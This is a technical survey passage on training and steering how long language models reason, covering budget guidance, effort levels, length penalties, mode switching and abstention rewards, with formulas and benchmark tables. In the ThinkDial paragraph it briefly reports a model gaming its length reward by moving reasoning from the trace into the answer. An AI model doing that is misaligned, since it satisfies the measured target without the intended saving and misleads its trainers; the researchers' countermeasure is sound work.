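Training can change a model in ways its developers didn't intend, and it is expensive. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance*, left the model untouched and trained a small second network to predict how much reasoning remains. The predictor reads the model's internal activations and, for each word the model might write next, estimates the chance that the trace will then end within the budget. The software multiplies the two probabilities:

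$$p(y_t \mid \text{budget}) \propto p(y_t) \times \Pr(\text{remaining length} \le \text{remaining budget} \mid y_t)$$

Suppose the model gives "Wait" a 60% chance of coming next and "Therefore" a 40% chance. If the trace has a 20% chance of ending in time after "Wait" and an 80% chance after "Therefore", multiplying the probabilities gives 0.12 and 0.32. These rescale to 27% and 73%, so the model will probably move towards its conclusion. The software makes this adjustment only at the start of each paragraph, where the model's predictions are usually least certain. The adjustment adds 0.6% to the running time of a 7-billion-parameter model.

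Li and colleagues compared this with budget forcing at similar average lengths. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored 93.0% with guidance, using 2,062 tokens, and 90.2% with forcing, using 2,545. Without a limit, it scored 96.2% using 4,613 tokens. On AIME 2024, the unrestricted model scored 73.3% using 13,660 tokens. At about 4,000 tokens, it scored 50.0% with guidance and 43.3% with forcing, a difference of two problems, so guidance recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost by shortening the trace.

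At least 75% of the guided traces on MATH-500 stayed within their budgets. A service that can't allow any overrun would still need a hard cap in addition to the steering.

### How developers train effort levels

Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, counts five or six effort levels in each model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. The article also describes the usual initial training for reasoning models, in which a program checks the final answer and gives the model a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning trace. It therefore gives the model no reason to write less at one effort setting than at another, so developers add a label and a penalty.

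The label goes into the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the user's question. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained these open models on three levels that a developer selects with a phrase such as "Reasoning: low". Other models take a number. The system prompt of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reproduced in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), gives an effort from 1 to 100, and Thinking Machines' *thinking effort* describes a scale from 0 to just under 1 for the company's model Inkling. For DeepSeek's maximum effort, one program adds a written instruction, quoted by the programmer Armin Ronacher, that demands an "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted". Ronacher also points out that changing the level changes the start of the prompt, so the service can't reuse its stored computations for the text that follows.

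The length penalty differs from one label to another. Suppose that, on some problems, 1,000-token traces are right 70% of the time and 6,000-token traces 90% of the time, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1. With a penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens, long traces get a higher average reward, 0.84 against 0.69. With a penalty of 0.05, short traces do better, 0.65 against 0.60. If the prompt includes "high" during training with the small penalty and "low" during training with the large one, the model learns to write long traces after "high" and short traces after "low". At inference, the prompt still includes the label, but no penalty is applied.

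ThinkDial, an openly published recipe by He, Yuan and colleagues (2025), follows this pattern. After a first round of reinforcement learning, it trains three modes with a different length reward for each. The medium mode uses half as many tokens as the high mode and loses less than 10% in performance. During training, some of the reasoning moved from the trace into the answer, which shortened the trace without reducing the total reasoning, so the researchers added a penalty for that too.

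Developers can also vary the limit on each attempt. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose effort setting determines the token budget of each training rollout. A length penalty favours the shorter of two equally correct solutions. DeepSeek's method seems to combine both approaches. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares a direct mode with a high and a maximum reasoning mode. According to a summary by Fireworks AI, which sells model training and hosting, the three modes differ in their length penalties, context lengths and response formats (*what deepseek v4 says about training platforms*).

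### Results outside mathematics

Most of this training uses mathematics because a program can easily check the answers. L1's control over length carried over only partly to other subjects. Its average output missed the requested length by 3% on mathematics, but by 21% on science and law-school admission questions and 41% on the general-knowledge questions of MMLU. The extra 500 training steps roughly halved the 21% and 41% errors. On MMLU, the model missed by the most when the requested length was long, and Aggarwal and Welleck suspect this is because long reasoning helps little there. Accuracy on the science and law questions still rose with the budget, much as it did on mathematics.

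The predictor in Budget Guidance was also trained only on mathematics. Li and colleagues tested it in four other areas with a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets.

| Test | No limit | Budget forcing | Budget Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 49.1% (5,838) | 39.9% (1,895) | 49.0% (1,704) |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 63.5% (849) | 60.1% (372) | 61.6% (362) |
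| Calculations from tables (TableBench) | 37.0% (906) | 22.4% (379) | 26.7% (381) |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 26.9% (3,509) | 28.8% (1,135) | 29.4% (1,138) |

Guidance scored higher than forcing in every comparison, but science was the only area where it clearly beat forcing and scored no lower than unlimited reasoning. On tables it scored ten points lower than unlimited reasoning, and on programming its lead over forcing was too small to distinguish the two methods.

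TALE's results on open-ended writing are weaker. Han and colleagues scored three such tasks with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference text. Scores fell on all three, including a drop from 0.20 to 0.07 on code summaries, though they describe the results as comparable or better. BLEU is a crude measure of quality, so the summaries may have worsened less than the scores suggest.

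Effort levels do change the length of reasoning in other fields. In *BiasTrace* (2026), gpt-oss-120b averaged 86 reasoning tokens at medium effort and 24 at low effort on questions that test for social bias, and it often wrote no trace at low effort. The levels can be very unevenly spaced, though. On the simulated research tasks of *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), Claude Opus's median output rose from 5,100 tokens at high effort to 47,000 at the next level, and most of its improvement came in that step.

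Whether the extra tokens help depends on the model and the task. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on company data, found that the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 18.3 points at low effort to 26.9 at medium, then fell to 26.2 at high. On the planning tasks of *MA-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra used 24 reasoning tokens at low effort and 3,533 at high effort, but its score changed by less than 0.03.

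### Obeying a budget and choosing one

GPT-6 Astra followed the effort setting on those planning tasks, but the setting was a poor choice because nearly all the extra tokens were wasted. Following a budget and choosing a suitable one for a task are separate abilities, and most of the training above teaches only the first. For example, the exact version of L1 uses however many tokens the user requests, whether the problem is easy or hard.

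TALE's live version requires the model to estimate a budget and then follow it, and tests show errors in both steps. Han and colleagues defined the ideal range for each question as the third of the workable budgets that led to the fewest tokens. The model's estimate fell in that range 61% of the time and otherwise missed it by 110 tokens on average. The estimates also tended to be too low. Doubling them raised accuracy from 67.3% to 72.7% but increased output by only a third, from 211 tokens to 280, so the model was also following its budgets loosely.

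*SelfBudgeter* (2025) trains a model to write down a token budget before it responds. The reward covers both the choice of budget and how well the response keeps to it. In the maximum version of L1, the user sets a ceiling and the model decides how far below it to stop. This let it outperform the exact version with as few as half the tokens.

The abstract of *E1* raises the more basic objection that a user can't choose a sensible numerical budget without already knowing how hard the problem is. *E1* instead trains the model on a relative effort setting, and at the highest setting the number of tokens adapts to the difficulty of the problem. The user still has to decide whether the answer is worth that effort, but no longer has to guess how many tokens it will take. Other methods, covered later, adjust for difficulty during training by scaling the length penalty to the model's success rate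 on each question.

The predictor in Budget Guidance could be a starting point for choosing budgets automatically. Before the model writes any reasoning, the predictor predicts longer traces for harder problems in both programming and mathematics. But it was trained on the lengths of complete traces, including any overthinking, so it estimates how much a model would write rather than how much reasoning the problem requires.

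## Switching between direct answers and long reasoning

The simplest budget choice is between a hybrid model's direct mode and its reasoning mode. The user can choose the mode, ChatGPT has used a router to choose it, and Claude's adaptive thinking leaves the choice to the model. Researchers have also trained open models to choose a mode with the first token they write, so that token predicts whether the question needs a long reasoning trace.

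### How one model gets two modes

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team built the hybrid models behind many of the results above. The team first trained a model only to reason, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of reasoning examples and direct answers. To make the reasoning examples, the team had the model work through its earlier training problems again and filtered the responses. The direct answers had no reasoning trace and covered a wider range of tasks, including translation, creative writing and role-play.

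In Qwen3's training examples, a flag in the prompt set whether the model should reason. The team left the flag out of some reasoning examples so that the model would reason by default. In the direct examples, the response still began with the markers that open and close a reasoning trace, with nothing between them. Developers now use this empty block to switch reasoning off. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how the software puts the block at the start of the response, and the model then answers directly because it did so in training. The smaller Qwen3 models learned both modes by imitating the larger ones, which took about a tenth of the computing time of the full training process.

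As a side effect, the mixture enabled the models to answer from a trace that software had cut short, even though they had not been trained on interrupted traces. Budget forcing requires this ability.

The table gives scores in each mode for the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B.

| Test | Direct mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 24.7 | 81.5 |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 37.7 | 80.3 |
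| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | 62.9 | 71.1 |
| Easier competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 91.2 | 98.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.2 | 83.4 |
| General requests (Arena-Hard) | 96.1 | 95.6 |

Reasoning adds anywhere from 0 to 57 points, so a switch that picked the right mode could save many tokens with little loss of accuracy.

The team built a hybrid partly because running two separate models costs more and is more complicated. In July 2025, however, Qwen announced that it would train direct and reasoning models separately to get the best quality from each. It later returned to combining them. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested separate Qwen3-Omni models for the two modes, but the newer Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 models it tested can each switch between modes.

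The same tests show that an empty block is not always equivalent to the official switch. The two produce the same prompt for Qwen3.5, but for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4, the official direct mode also changes other parts of the prompt. When the researchers kept these two models' reasoning prompt and only emptied the trace, accuracy on images and video was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower than in the official direct mode.

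### Direct mode at equal cost

A model trained only to reason first can also answer directly. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by filling in the reasoning trace with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", and letting the model continue. With no token limit, answering directly used a fifth to a half as many tokens as reasoning first, but was less accurate on a single attempt on most test sets. On two sets of formal theorem-proving problems, it was about as accurate.

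Ma and colleagues then compared the modes at equal token limits, using budget forcing to make both answer at the limit. At about 700 tokens, direct mode scored 51.3% on the AMC 2023 mathematics contest and reasoning mode scored 28.9%. Direct mode generally stayed ahead up to about 3,000 tokens, but at around 3,500 reasoning mode was more accurate on a single attempt. On LiveCodeBench, however, reasoning mode led even at low budgets. Ma and colleagues think this is because skipping the reasoning trace saved few tokens on those programming problems.

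These results resemble the later crossovers that Nie and colleagues measured, and probably also reflect unfinished traces. They provide little evidence about how the modes compare when the trace can finish. Tu and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter version of the model without a tight limit. On AIME 2024, direct mode scored 16.7% using 4,222 tokens, and reasoning mode scored 50.0% using 13,008 tokens.

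On some tasks, a capped reasoning trace is better than none. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested Qwen-3.8-Flash in a cooperative game in which teams must take the right actions on a bomb that changes as they play. Teams succeeded in 20.4% of games in direct mode, 30.6% with traces capped at 4,096 tokens, and 59.7% with no cap. The capped traces helped mostly because fewer teams ran out of time. They did not reduce the number of wrong actions, which rose from 97 to 109.

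Direct mode does better when the model can make several attempts. In Ma and colleagues' tests at around 3,500 tokens per attempt, direct mode was already more likely than reasoning mode to produce at least one right answer in two attempts. This helps only if something can identify the right answer. In theorem proving, where a proof checker can do this, parallel direct attempts outperformed reasoning mode with a seventh of the waiting time and a quarter of the total tokens. On olympiad mathematics, where the researchers had to select answers by the model's confidence, direct attempts were also more accurate and took a ninth of the time. Running attempts in parallel saves time but not necessarily tokens, because every attempt uses them.

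### A bonus for answering directly

In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to choose between answering directly and reasoning first. To check that this could help, they first compared the two modes on MATH-500, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with up to 16,000 tokens available. Direct answers were about as accurate as reasoning on levels 1 to 3, and slightly more accurate on level 1. Reasoning clearly helped only on the harder levels.

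Their goal was to maximise the use of direct mode without letting accuracy fall:

$$\text{maximise } \Pr(\text{direct mode}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{accuracy} \ge \text{accuracy of the original model}$$

Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a strict condition like this, so they turned it into a score for each attempt:

$$A = \delta \times \mathbb{1}[\text{direct mode}] + R - \bar{R}_{\text{ref}}$$

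$R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. $\bar{R}_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's success rate on the same question, measured over 16 attempts before training. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 in direct mode and 0 otherwise, so $\delta$ is a bonus for answering directly. Training makes direct mode more likely on a question only if its success rate plus $\delta$ exceeds both reasoning mode's success rate and the original model's.

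Suppose $\delta$ is 0.05, the value in the main experiments, and both reasoning mode and the original model are right 90% of the time. If direct mode is right 88% of the time, its average score is 0.03, compared with 0 for reasoning mode, so training favours direct mode. At 60%, its average score is −0.25, and training favours reasoning. The score therefore allows a loss of up to 5 percentage points of accuracy on a question, which the original condition would have ruled out.

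The next table shows how the bonus affected a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The last two columns are averages over the three test sets, compared with the original model in reasoning mode.

| Bonus $\delta$ | Direct on GSM8K | Direct on MATH-500 | Direct on AIME 2024 | Change in accuracy | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.4% | 50.0% | 0.2% | +5.5 points | −32.8% |
| 0.02 | 75.7% | 62.6% | 21.3% | +2.9 points | −38.6% |
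| 0.05 | 86.9% | 76.8% | 40.4% | +2.4 points | −53.0% |
| 0.1 | 91.7% | 90.4% | 83.5% | −0.5 points | −64.5% |

Even with no bonus, the model learned to answer most grade-school problems directly. Raising the bonus from 0 to 0.1 mostly moved hard problems into direct mode, and AIME accuracy fell from 34.8% to 26.7%.

The higher accuracy doesn't show that switching makes a model more accurate, because the AdaptThink model was also trained on about 40,000 mathematics problems, while the original model had no further training. Zhang and colleagues trained another model on the same problems with a length penalty and no direct mode. Its accuracy rose by 2.0 points and its responses were 25.3% shorter. Compared with that method, the main advantage of switching was a larger reduction in response length.

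### Why training collapses into one mode

A model learning to choose between direct answers and long reasoning can easily stop using one of them. One reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward responses the model produces. A model trained always to reason almost never starts its response by closing the reasoning trace, so it gets no direct answers to learn from. When Zhang and colleagues used the standard GRPO algorithm, the model never learned to answer directly. Its average response length on MATH-500 fell to about 3,500 tokens and then rose again, while AdaptThink's fell below 2,000.

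AdaptThink prevents this by fixing the first token of each attempt during training. Half of the attempts at each question start with the marker that closes the trace, and the other half start with a word that usually opens long reasoning, such as "Alright". The model generates the rest, and the training formula corrects for the forced split. Because the split stays equal throughout training, a mode that does badly at first is still tried later, when it may have improved. After training, the model generates the first token too.

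Collapse can also happen to a model that starts with both modes. In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model two special tokens, one for short answers and one for long reasoning. They fine-tuned it on pairs of responses to the same question, a long one from DeepSeek-R1 and a short one from a small mathematics model, each beginning with the matching token. After this warm-up, the model could write in both styles and was about equally likely to use either.

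Reinforcement learning then taught it which to choose. A right short answer earned 1, a right long answer earned slightly less, $1 - \gamma$, and any wrong answer earned −1. If the success rates are $p_s$ for short answers and $p_l$ for long ones, the average rewards are $2p_s - 1$ and $(2 - \gamma)p_l - 1$. Short answers therefore earn more when

$$p_s > \left(1 - \frac{\gamma}{2}\right) p_l$$

With a $\gamma$ of 0.1, for example, a question that long reasoning solves 90% of the time should get a short answer if short answers succeed more than 85.5% of the time.

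This reward was not enough to keep both modes in use. Ordinary GRPO averages the training signal over all the tokens in a response, so the mode token's weight shrinks as the response gets longer. Its weight is 1/501 in a 500-token answer and 1/6,001 in a 6,000-token answer, which gives the shorter answer about twelve times as much influence on the choice of mode. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, fewer than 10 of the 1,024 responses sampled at each step were long within 120 training steps.

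Thinkless separates the two parts of the signal. Writing $\ell_0$ for the training term of the mode token and $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_T$ for those of the $T$ tokens after it, the change is

$$\frac{1}{T+1}\left(\ell_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t\right) \quad \longrightarrow \quad \alpha\,\ell_0 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t$$

The mode token now has the same weight, $\alpha = 1/1000$, however long the response is. At a much larger weight of 0.5, the model settled on a mode so fast that it could assign a question to long reasoning before its short answers had time to improve. At 1/1000, long responses first became more common, because they were more accurate, and then less common as the short answers got better.

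The table compares the result with the original reasoning model, giving accuracy and, in brackets, average tokens.

| Test | Original model | Thinkless | Share in reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.5% (1,919) | 84.2% (624) | 13.3% |
| Minerva Algebra | 95.8% (3,029) | 94.6% (1,144) | 25.9% |
| MATH-500 | 86.1% (5,675) | 81.8% (2,555) | 51.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 28.0% (18,063) | 27.3% (7,099) | 100% |

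The model reasoned more often on harder test sets, but on MATH-500 it lost more than 4 points. On AIME it always reasoned, so its 61% reduction in tokens came entirely from shorter traces. Token counts alone therefore can't show how well a model chooses between answering directly and reasoning.

### Choosing a mode and a length together

Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, train both decisions at once. Their method borrows AdaptThink's equal split between modes and adds a bonus that shrinks as a trace gets longer:

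$$r = V(1 + \lambda\delta) - s, \qquad \lambda = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{in direct mode} \\ e^{-sT/\tau} & \text{in reasoning mode} \end{cases}$$

$V$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\delta$ is 0.05, and $T$ is the number of tokens used. The original model attempts the same question 16 times; $s$ is 0.9 times its success rate, and $\tau$ is the average length of those attempts.

A correct direct answer always earns the full bonus of 0.05. A correct answer in reasoning mode that uses as many tokens as the original model's average earns 0.020 if the original model always solves the question, and 0.046 if it solves it one time in ten. The reward therefore encourages direct answers on easy questions, while reasoning length has almost no effect on the reward for hard ones. The method also compares rewards across questions in a batch, so that a long correct solution to a hard question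 still counts as a good result.

On MATH-500, When2Think used reasoning mode for about a fifth of its responses at difficulty level 1, and the share rose with each level, to over 70% at level 5. The next table compares the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model with the original and with DeepScaleR, which was trained on the same problems but always reasons, and gives average tokens in brackets. For AIME and for GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems, a problem counts as solved if at least one of three attempts is right.

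| Test | Original model | When2Think | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, level 1 | 92.1% (1,199) | 95.8% (619) | 94.0% (1,250) |
| MATH-500, level 5 | 71.0% (6,830) | 70.7% (4,554) | 75.8% (4,703) |
| GSM-Plus | 79.4% (590) | 85.7% (1,052) | 85.4% (1,358) |
| AIME 2024 | 46.0% (14,195) | 56.0% (10,236) | 58.0% (8,473) |
| AIME 2025 | 32.0% (12,616) | 40.0% (9,549) | 39.3% (8,074) |

When2Think used 27.9% fewer tokens than the original model on AIME 2024 and solved more problems. But it used reasoning mode for every AIME problem in both years, so switching did not contribute to these results. DeepScaleR did about as well with fewer tokens, which suggests that much of the improvement came from further training on mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter version of When2Think used 8% more tokens than its original model on AIME 2024, though it solved more problems.

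Switching saved the most tokens on easy questions. Shim and colleagues also trained a version without the forced direct attempts. On GSM-Plus, that version used 1,652 tokens, compared with 1,052 for the full method, and was 1.1 points more accurate. On AIME 2024, the two versions were almost the same.

When Shim and colleagues retested AdaptThink, it answered 48% of the AIME 2024 problems directly. The rewards may explain part of the difference from When2Think. AdaptThink gives its bonus for any direct answer, right or wrong, so direct mode earns a higher reward on problems that neither mode can solve. When2Think gives the bonus only for right answers, so its bonus doesn't favor direct mode on those problems. AdaptThink's rule makes more sense if the aim is to save tokens, because long reasoning is wasted on problems the model can't solve. But the rule also risks training the model to answer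 directly when reasoning would sometimes succeed. In the retest, AdaptThink used 5,806 tokens per AIME 2024 problem and solved 44.7%.

Neither model used direct mode much outside mathematics, the only subject in their training. On a test covering 13 disciplines, When2Think reasoned on 97% to 99% of the questions outside mathematics, depending on their difficulty. AdaptThink answered only about 16% of MMLU's general-knowledge questions directly. Reasoning this often may be right for such small models, however, since the original 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 15 points lower on MMLU when Zhang and colleagues made it answer every question directly.

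### What the first token commits the model to

The first token determines whether a response has a separate reasoning trace, but the model can still reason in the answer itself. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six models with their reasoning modes switched off or set as low as possible, and used another model to check the answers for visible steps of inference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash included such steps in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions. Steps were less common on multiple-choice questions and least common on yes-or-no questions.

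This visible working seems to matter. When Lei and colleagues strictly instructed models to give only the answer to open-ended questions, the five models whose reasoning could be fully disabled complied about 40% of the time, and their average accuracy fell by about 15 points. Direct mode's good results at low budgets therefore come largely from short worked solutions, and a developer who also forbids the working should expect lower accuracy.

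Models can reason at length even after choosing direct mode. Zhang and colleagues found that training raised the share of direct answers containing words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" from 0.9% to 4.2% in the 7-billion-parameter model, but not in the smaller one. The problem was more serious in Thinkless. When Shim and colleagues tested it on olympiad problems, its "short" responses averaged 9,785 tokens, more than its responses in reasoning mode. On AIME 2024, the model chose short mode only 2% of the time, but those responses averaged 18,897 tokens and none was correct.

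Wrongly starting with a direct answer is therefore harder to correct than wrongly starting a trace. If a model starts a trace on an easy question, the model or software can close it after a few lines. But none of these three methods trains a model to go back and open a trace once it has started a direct answer to a hard question. It can only continue working in the answer, where its training has favoured short solutions.

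A choice made at the first token also can't account for anything that happens later, such as a mistake in the reasoning. Tu and colleagues make this objection to all difficulty estimates fixed at the start, including those from separate predictors. The choice is also partly random. Thinkless gives each question a probability of reasoning, and on MATH-500 these probabilities range smoothly from almost 0 to 1, so a question with a probability near the middle may get a different mode each time it is asked.

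If software can detect that a direct answer is wrong, it can run the question again in reasoning mode. On GSM-Plus, When2Think's direct responses averaged 538 tokens and its reasoning responses 1,401. At those lengths, a failed direct attempt followed by reasoning would use about 38% more tokens than reasoning from the start.

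## Length penalties scaled to measured success rates

To train a model to save tokens on easy problems, developers need to know which problems are easy for it. Reinforcement learning already produces this information, because the model attempts each training problem several times, often 16, and a program checks the answers. The share of right answers is the model's success rate on that problem. Computing this rate takes no extra sampling, as Chen, Yuan and colleagues point out in *The Overthinker's DIET* (2025).

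The estimated success rate is rough. For a problem that the model solves half the time, the standard error is 18 percentage points with 8 rollouts and 12.5 with 16. But the estimate directly measures how hard the problem is for that model, and it lets the length penalty vary by problem, whereas L1's reward applies the same penalty per token on every problem.

### Charging more for tokens on easy problems

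Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, multiply the length penalty by the success rate:

$$r = c - \beta\, n \max\left(s, \tfrac{1}{K}\right)$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $n$ is the number of tokens in the rollout, $K$ is the number of rollouts, $s$ is the share of rollouts that are right, and $\beta$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The minimum of $1/K$ keeps a small penalty on problems that no rollout solves. With eight rollouts, the penalty per token is eight times as large on a problem that every rollout solves as on one that a single rollout solves.

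*CODA* also adds a bonus for longer right answers on hard problems:

$$r = c\left[1 + (b\, w_{\text{hard}} - a\, w_{\text{easy}})\,\sigma(z)\right]$$

$$w_{\text{easy}} = \max\left(\frac{s - 0.75}{0.25},\ 0\right), \qquad w_{\text{hard}} = \max\left(\frac{0.25 - s}{0.25},\ 0\right)$$

The weight $w_{\text{easy}}$ applies only above a success rate of 75%, and $w_{\text{hard}}$ only below 25%. Both $a$ and $b$ are 0.2. The variable $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the rollout's length exceeds the average for the same problem, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1.

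Suppose the model attempts two problems eight times each. It solves the easy one every time, so $w_{\text{easy}}$ is 1, and the hard one once, so $w_{\text{hard}}$ is 0.5.

| Rollout | Easy problem (8 of 8 right) | Hard problem (1 of 8 right) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, one standard deviation shorter than average | 0.946 | 1.027 |
| Right, average length | 0.900 | 1.050 |
| Right, one standard deviation longer than average | 0.854 | 1.073 |
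| Wrong | none | 0 |

On the easy problem, the rollouts' rewards differ only because of length, so training favours the short ones. On the hard problem, the one right answer earns far more than the seven wrong ones, whatever their lengths. With eight rollouts, the bonus applies only when at most one answer is right, so it can never favour a long right answer over a short one to the same problem. *CODA* uses 16 rollouts, so the bonus can apply when up to three are right, but it probably still does little, since its size hardly affected performance in the experiments.

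The next table gives accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 40,000 mathematics problems, with average tokens in brackets. The threshold method comes from *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) and applies a length penalty only when the success rate is high enough.

| Test | No penalty | Uniform penalty | Threshold penalty | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.5% (825) | 92.5% (391) | 92.5% (326) | 92.5% (311) |
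| MATH | 87.8% (2,270) | 87.5% (1,801) | 86.7% (1,598) | 87.6% (1,700) |
| AIME 2024 | 29.6% (8,077) | 25.4% (7,327) | 26.7% (6,745) | 29.6% (8,023) |
| AIME 2025 | 22.1% (7,389) | 20.8% (6,247) | 18.8% (5,950) | 22.9% (7,275) |

CODA cut tokens by 62% on grade-school problems but barely reduced them on AIME, where the other two penalties lowered accuracy. Each of those losses is only about one problem in 30, but the same pattern appeared at all three model sizes. CODA's AIME traces were no longer than those of the model trained without a penalty, so the benefit came from preserving the reasoning on hard problems, not extending it. When the researchers also gave the bonus to wrong answers, traces grew much longer and accuracy didn't improve.

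Xiang and colleagues tested their penalty on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a cap of 4,096 tokens. On MATH-500, average length fell from 2,326 tokens to 646 and accuracy from 81% to 80%. On AIME, length fell from 3,906 tokens to 2,254, while accuracy rose from 22% to 24%. But an average of 3,906 means the cap cut off most of the original model's AIME traces, so the comparison can't show whether the trained model would be less accurate than the original on hard problems if both had room to finish.

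GRPO can undo this scaling because it usually divides each rollout's reward by the standard deviation within its group. If every rollout is right, the rewards differ only through the length penalty, and the division magnifies even a tiny penalty to full strength. The same happens if every rollout is wrong, so the model learns to shorten its attempts on the problems where the penalty was meant to be weakest. In the main experiments of *Just Enough Thinking*, $\beta$ was $10^{-7}$, so the penalty for 10,000 tokens was at most 0.001, and its effect probably depended heavily on this magnification.

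Chen and colleagues solve the problem by normalising the two parts separately and scaling the length part afterwards:

$$A = A_{\text{answer}} - \alpha\, s\, A_{\text{length}}$$

$A_{\text{answer}}$ and $A_{\text{length}}$ are the normalised scores for correctness and length, and $\alpha$ sets the maximum penalty. *OckBench* (2025), a test of token efficiency, reports that simple token penalties often make performance collapse for this reason. Training one model with the separated version raised its accuracy from 14.5% to 15.5%. *CODA* also avoids the distortion, by subtracting the group's average reward without dividing by the spread.

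Some developers protect hard problems by limiting when the penalty applies. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trains a model to judge code, penalises only long rollouts with high rewards, and only if at least a quarter of the group shares the top reward. In a comparison run with a constant penalty, the median response fell from 17,200 tokens to 12,900, but one measure of success also fell, from 62.3% to 59.1%. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), which trains a general-purpose model on five kinds of task, scales the penalty by success rate only for right answers. Wrong answers that run too long get the full penalty, however hard the problem.

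### Hard problems and hopeless ones

All these rewards treat a low success rate as a reason to allow more tokens. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAST*, make this explicit by computing a token budget for each problem:

$$B = s\,\bar{n}_{\text{right}} + (1 - s)\,n_{\max}$$

$\bar{n}_{\text{right}}$ is the average length of the right answers, and $n_{\max}$ is the maximum length, 4,096 tokens in training. If the model solves a problem in all eight attempts, using 600 tokens on average, the budget is 600. If it solves the problem in one of eight attempts, using 2,000 tokens, the budget is 3,834. If it never succeeds, the budget is 4,096. The reward for a wrong answer rises with length until the answer reaches the budget. On a problem the model never solves, a wrong answer scores −0.78 at 1,000 tokens and −0.10 at 4,096.

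In *Nice Fold or Hero Call*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a single difficulty scale does not distinguish hard but solvable problems from those beyond the model, like questions B and C in the opening allocation example. They ran Qwen3-4B 16 times on each problem in Omni-Math, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, and found that it used nearly as many tokens on problems it never solved as on those it solved 1 to 15 times.

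Earlier training methods left most of this waste in place. On problems that the original model never solved, CODA still used 92% of the original tokens, and DR.SAF, another method based on success rates, used 76%. On problems that the original model could solve but not reliably, DR.SAF cut token use to 61% with a net loss of three correct answers, compared with 47 for a uniform length penalty.

Extra length on failed problems is still useful, though. *DAST* trains on pairs of responses, some of which favour the longer of two wrong answers. When Shen and colleagues removed those pairs, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 93.6% to 90.0%, and its average response length halved. Encouraging longer attempts seems to preserve accuracy on problems the model could solve, but a success rate of zero doesn't distinguish those problems from ones it can't solve.

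### Rewarding abstention

Zhou and colleagues' method, Budget-Efficient Thinking (BET), gives the model the option of declining a problem. Before reasoning, the model writes down its estimated chance of success and the share of the maximum length it expects to need. It then either solves the problem or marks it unsolvable and stops. The model first learns this format from 20,000 examples, including 6,931 abstentions on problems that it had failed in a single attempt. Reinforcement learning with 16 rollouts per problem then teaches it when to abstain, using this reward:

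$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for a right answer} \\ -0.2\, n / n_{\max} & \text{for a wrong answer} \\ 0.1 & \text{for abstaining when no rollout is right} \\ -0.8 & \text{for abstaining when any rollout is right} \end{cases}$$

If the success rate is above 20%, a second term adds at most 0.3 for a correct answer shorter than the average length of the shortest 30% of correct answers. A third term penalises errors in the model's two estimates, and counts an underestimated budget twice as heavily as an overestimated one.

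One success among the 16 rollouts turns the reward for abstaining into a large penalty. If the other 15 rollouts all attempt the problem, abstaining has a higher expected reward than a full-length attempt only when the success rate is below about 2.4%. If all 16 rollouts abstain, the software makes one attempt the problem. Otherwise, the measured success rate would stay at zero even after the model became able to solve it.

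The table compares methods on Qwen3-4B, with average reasoning tokens in brackets. The first column averages scores on four sets of mathematics problems, the only subject used in training. The second averages scores on tests of science, narrative reasoning and logic. Abstentions count as wrong answers.

| Method | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.6% (10,500) | 62.4% (6,600) |
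| Uniform length penalty | 71.4% (7,500) | 61.0% (3,900) |
| CODA | 74.3% (8,400) | 62.9% (4,800) |
| DR.SAF | 74.5% (6,300) | 62.0% (3,400) |
| BET | 74.9% (4,600) | 63.5% (2,900) |
| BET, abstention reward of 0.05 | 75.9% (5,800) | 64.8% (3,700) |

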